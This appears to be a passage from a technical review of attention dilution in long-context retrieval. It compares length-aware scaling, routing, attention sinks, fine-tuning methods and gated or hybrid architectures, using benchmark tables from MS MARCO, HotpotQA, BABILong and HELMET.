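| BlockSearch, unmodified | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Learned sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Length-aware scaling | 16.5 | 56.8 | 1.3 |
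| Routing to 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | – |
| Scaling and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 13.5 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 2.9 |

The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its results table. The text gives 17.8 for scaling and 20.0 for the combination on MS MARCO, and 74.5 for the combination on HotpotQA. The differences are at most eight of 400 queries and do not affect the conclusions.

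The dilution explanation predicts that the sink would fail. Adding a constant to the denominator shrinks every token's share by the same factor, so the target's share relative to the distractors does not change. But the experiment barely tested the sink, because the team switched it off during evaluation. Switching it back on raised accuracy on MS MARCO only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Scaling had a much larger effect. It restored accuracy to about 17%, even though the target's median attention mass in the retrieval heads of layer 19 was still only 0.019 with 10,000 passages. More than 80% of queries still failed, so the median describes a query that the model got wrong. The target may have received much more attention in the queries that succeeded.

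The relationship between attention and accuracy is also similar in the scaled and unmodified models:

| Model | Passages | Median attention mass on the target | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 2,500 | 0.142 | 49.8% |
| Unmodified | 2,500 | 0.102 | 43.8% |
| Scaled | 5,000 | 0.057 | 33.8% |
| Scaled | 10,000 | 0.019 | 16.5% |
| Unmodified | 5,000 | 0.018 | 18.8% |
| Unmodified | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

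The scaled model with 10,000 passages and the unmodified one with 5,000 had almost the same attention mass and similar accuracy, so attention mass seems to predict accuracy better than collection size does. In this model, a median mass of 0.019 goes with about one right answer in six.

Scaling also changed more than the normalization in layer 19. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 passages, the target's highest score fell by 45% in the unmodified model but rose by 21% in the scaled model. The scaling factor grew by 28% to 48%, depending on whether N counts tokens or passages, so the scaled model's score before scaling fell by less than 20%. The query matched the target much better than in the unmodified model, perhaps because earlier layers passed on less content from the wrong passages, or because training had produced different weights.

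Even so, the target's median odds fell 764-fold over this range. If the margins had stayed the same and no distractor had outscored the target, 20 times as many passages could have lowered the odds at most 20-fold. In a typical failed query, some distractors probably outscored the target, and sharper attention increases their advantage. The same problem could explain why scaling did so little on LIMIT, where every distractor is another biography in the same format.

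Routing is a better test of dilution because it used BlockSearch's original weights. It kept 256 passages, which included the target for 96% of MS MARCO queries, and removed only passages that ranked lower in layer 16. If a few strong distractors had caused the entire collapse, routing would have kept most of them, and accuracy should have stayed near zero. Accuracy instead recovered to 18.8%, which suggests that the thousands of weaker passages caused much of the collapse.

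It also narrows down where that damage occurred. The layers up to the routing step still processed all 10,000 passages, so any effect they had on the query did not prevent a correct answer later.

There are two reservations about this result. A passage that ranked low in layer 16 could still have become a strong distractor in a later layer. Also, BlockSearch was trained on exactly 256 passages at a time, and routing returned the later layers to that number, so the result fits the training-data explanation as well as it fits dilution.

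### Better training with the same softmax

Other methods keep the softmax and change the training. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning on long texts teaches a model little about how to use them, because most of the model's attention goes to the attention sink and to favored positions. They call this dilution, though it differs from the effect of adding distractors.

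In each training step, their method fits a small set of temporary weights to the example, updates the model while these weights are in place, and then discards them. Context tokens can also attend in both directions during training, which is meant to remove the sink. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations of up to 4,096 tokens and tested it on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through the text.

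| Training method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both | 84.4% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

In one 4,096-token example, the full method cut the sink's share of attention from 30.1% to 0.06% and tripled the share going to the context's content. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone lowered accuracy. Most of the gain came from the temporary weights, which adjust the feedforward layers and affect attention only indirectly.

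The method seems to help the model combine facts more than find them. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 37% to 67% on questions about the order of events, but fell from 57% to 52% on questions that need a single fact.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, targeted retrieval heads more directly. They switched them off in a model, collected the worse answers it then gave to ordinary chat requests, and trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens.

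About half of that gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. Switching off other heads to produce the worse answers raised the score to 47.2, and using answers from a smaller model raised it to 47.5. In Qwen3-8B, switching off random heads worked slightly better at that length than switching off retrieval heads. Llama's score on synthetic retrieval rose only from 95.1 to 95.4, while its score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.7 to 18.2.

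After training, the targeted heads in Llama more often gave their highest attention to the token the model was about to copy. Training on short texts can therefore improve how heads rank tokens in a long one. This result does not test dilution by number, because neither the softmax nor the number of tokens changed.

### Comparing whole architectures

Large models already use some of these ideas. Anson and colleagues list Qwen and Llama 4 among the models with length-aware scaling. Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window, uses a fixed-size memory instead of softmax attention in 69 of its 93 layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

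Rizwan and colleagues tried to fill this gap in September 2026 with four small models: one with ordinary softmax attention, one with a gate on the attention output, and two hybrids modeled on Kimi K3. Each had about a million parameters and was trained on 96-token texts. At that length, the softmax model answered 32% of the questions correctly and the gated model 28%. Picking a value at random from the text would give 25%. The hybrids scored about 6%, below the 8% expected from blind guessing. The researchers say this is probably because they left out a component that real models of this type use.

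The comparison therefore cannot show which design retrieves best. Its clearest result is that when the softmax model was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention fell from 32% to 5% and accuracy stayed about the same. A strong attention sink evidently did not cause this model's retrieval errors.

Gating looks more promising in the 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite. It raised the model's RULER score from 31.7 to 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, which is beyond the model's training length. The gate scales a head's output after the softmax has divided attention among the tokens, so it cannot directly increase the target's share relative to the distractors. The improvement must have another cause, such as the gate suppressing heads whose output isn't useful or the model learning different weights during training.

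### How much a successful remedy proves

A new attention function may improve retrieval for reasons other than reduced dilution. A model trained with it learns different queries, keys and values, which could widen the target's margin or help later layers use the target's content.

The results on LIMIT suggest that this happens. With 46 biographies in the context, BlockSearch answered 35.4% of the questions correctly without scaling and 50.1% with it. Dilution from a growing collection cannot explain this 15-point difference, because the context held far fewer than the 256 passages BlockSearch trained on.

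In Nakanishi's experiments, introducing scaling after pretraining, or for the last eighth of pretraining, helped the model find hidden numbers in long texts, but far less than using it from the start. All three models used the same attention formula during the test, so the difference must come from what they had learned.

A version with s fixed at 1 also retrieved noticeably worse than the version that learned s. Yet the two can compute the same functions, because the query weights can absorb a constant factor. With only one trained model per version, the gap may reflect chance differences between training runs.

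A researcher could separate the effect of normalization from that of the learned weights by changing the scaling factor only at test time. For example, a model trained with scaling on 4,000-token inputs could process the same 64,000-token input twice, once with the factor for 64,000 tokens and once with the factor for 4,000. If accuracy fell sharply with the smaller factor, and the target kept its rank but lost attention mass, dilution would be the likely cause. If accuracy stayed high, the learned weights would be the main reason for the model's success.
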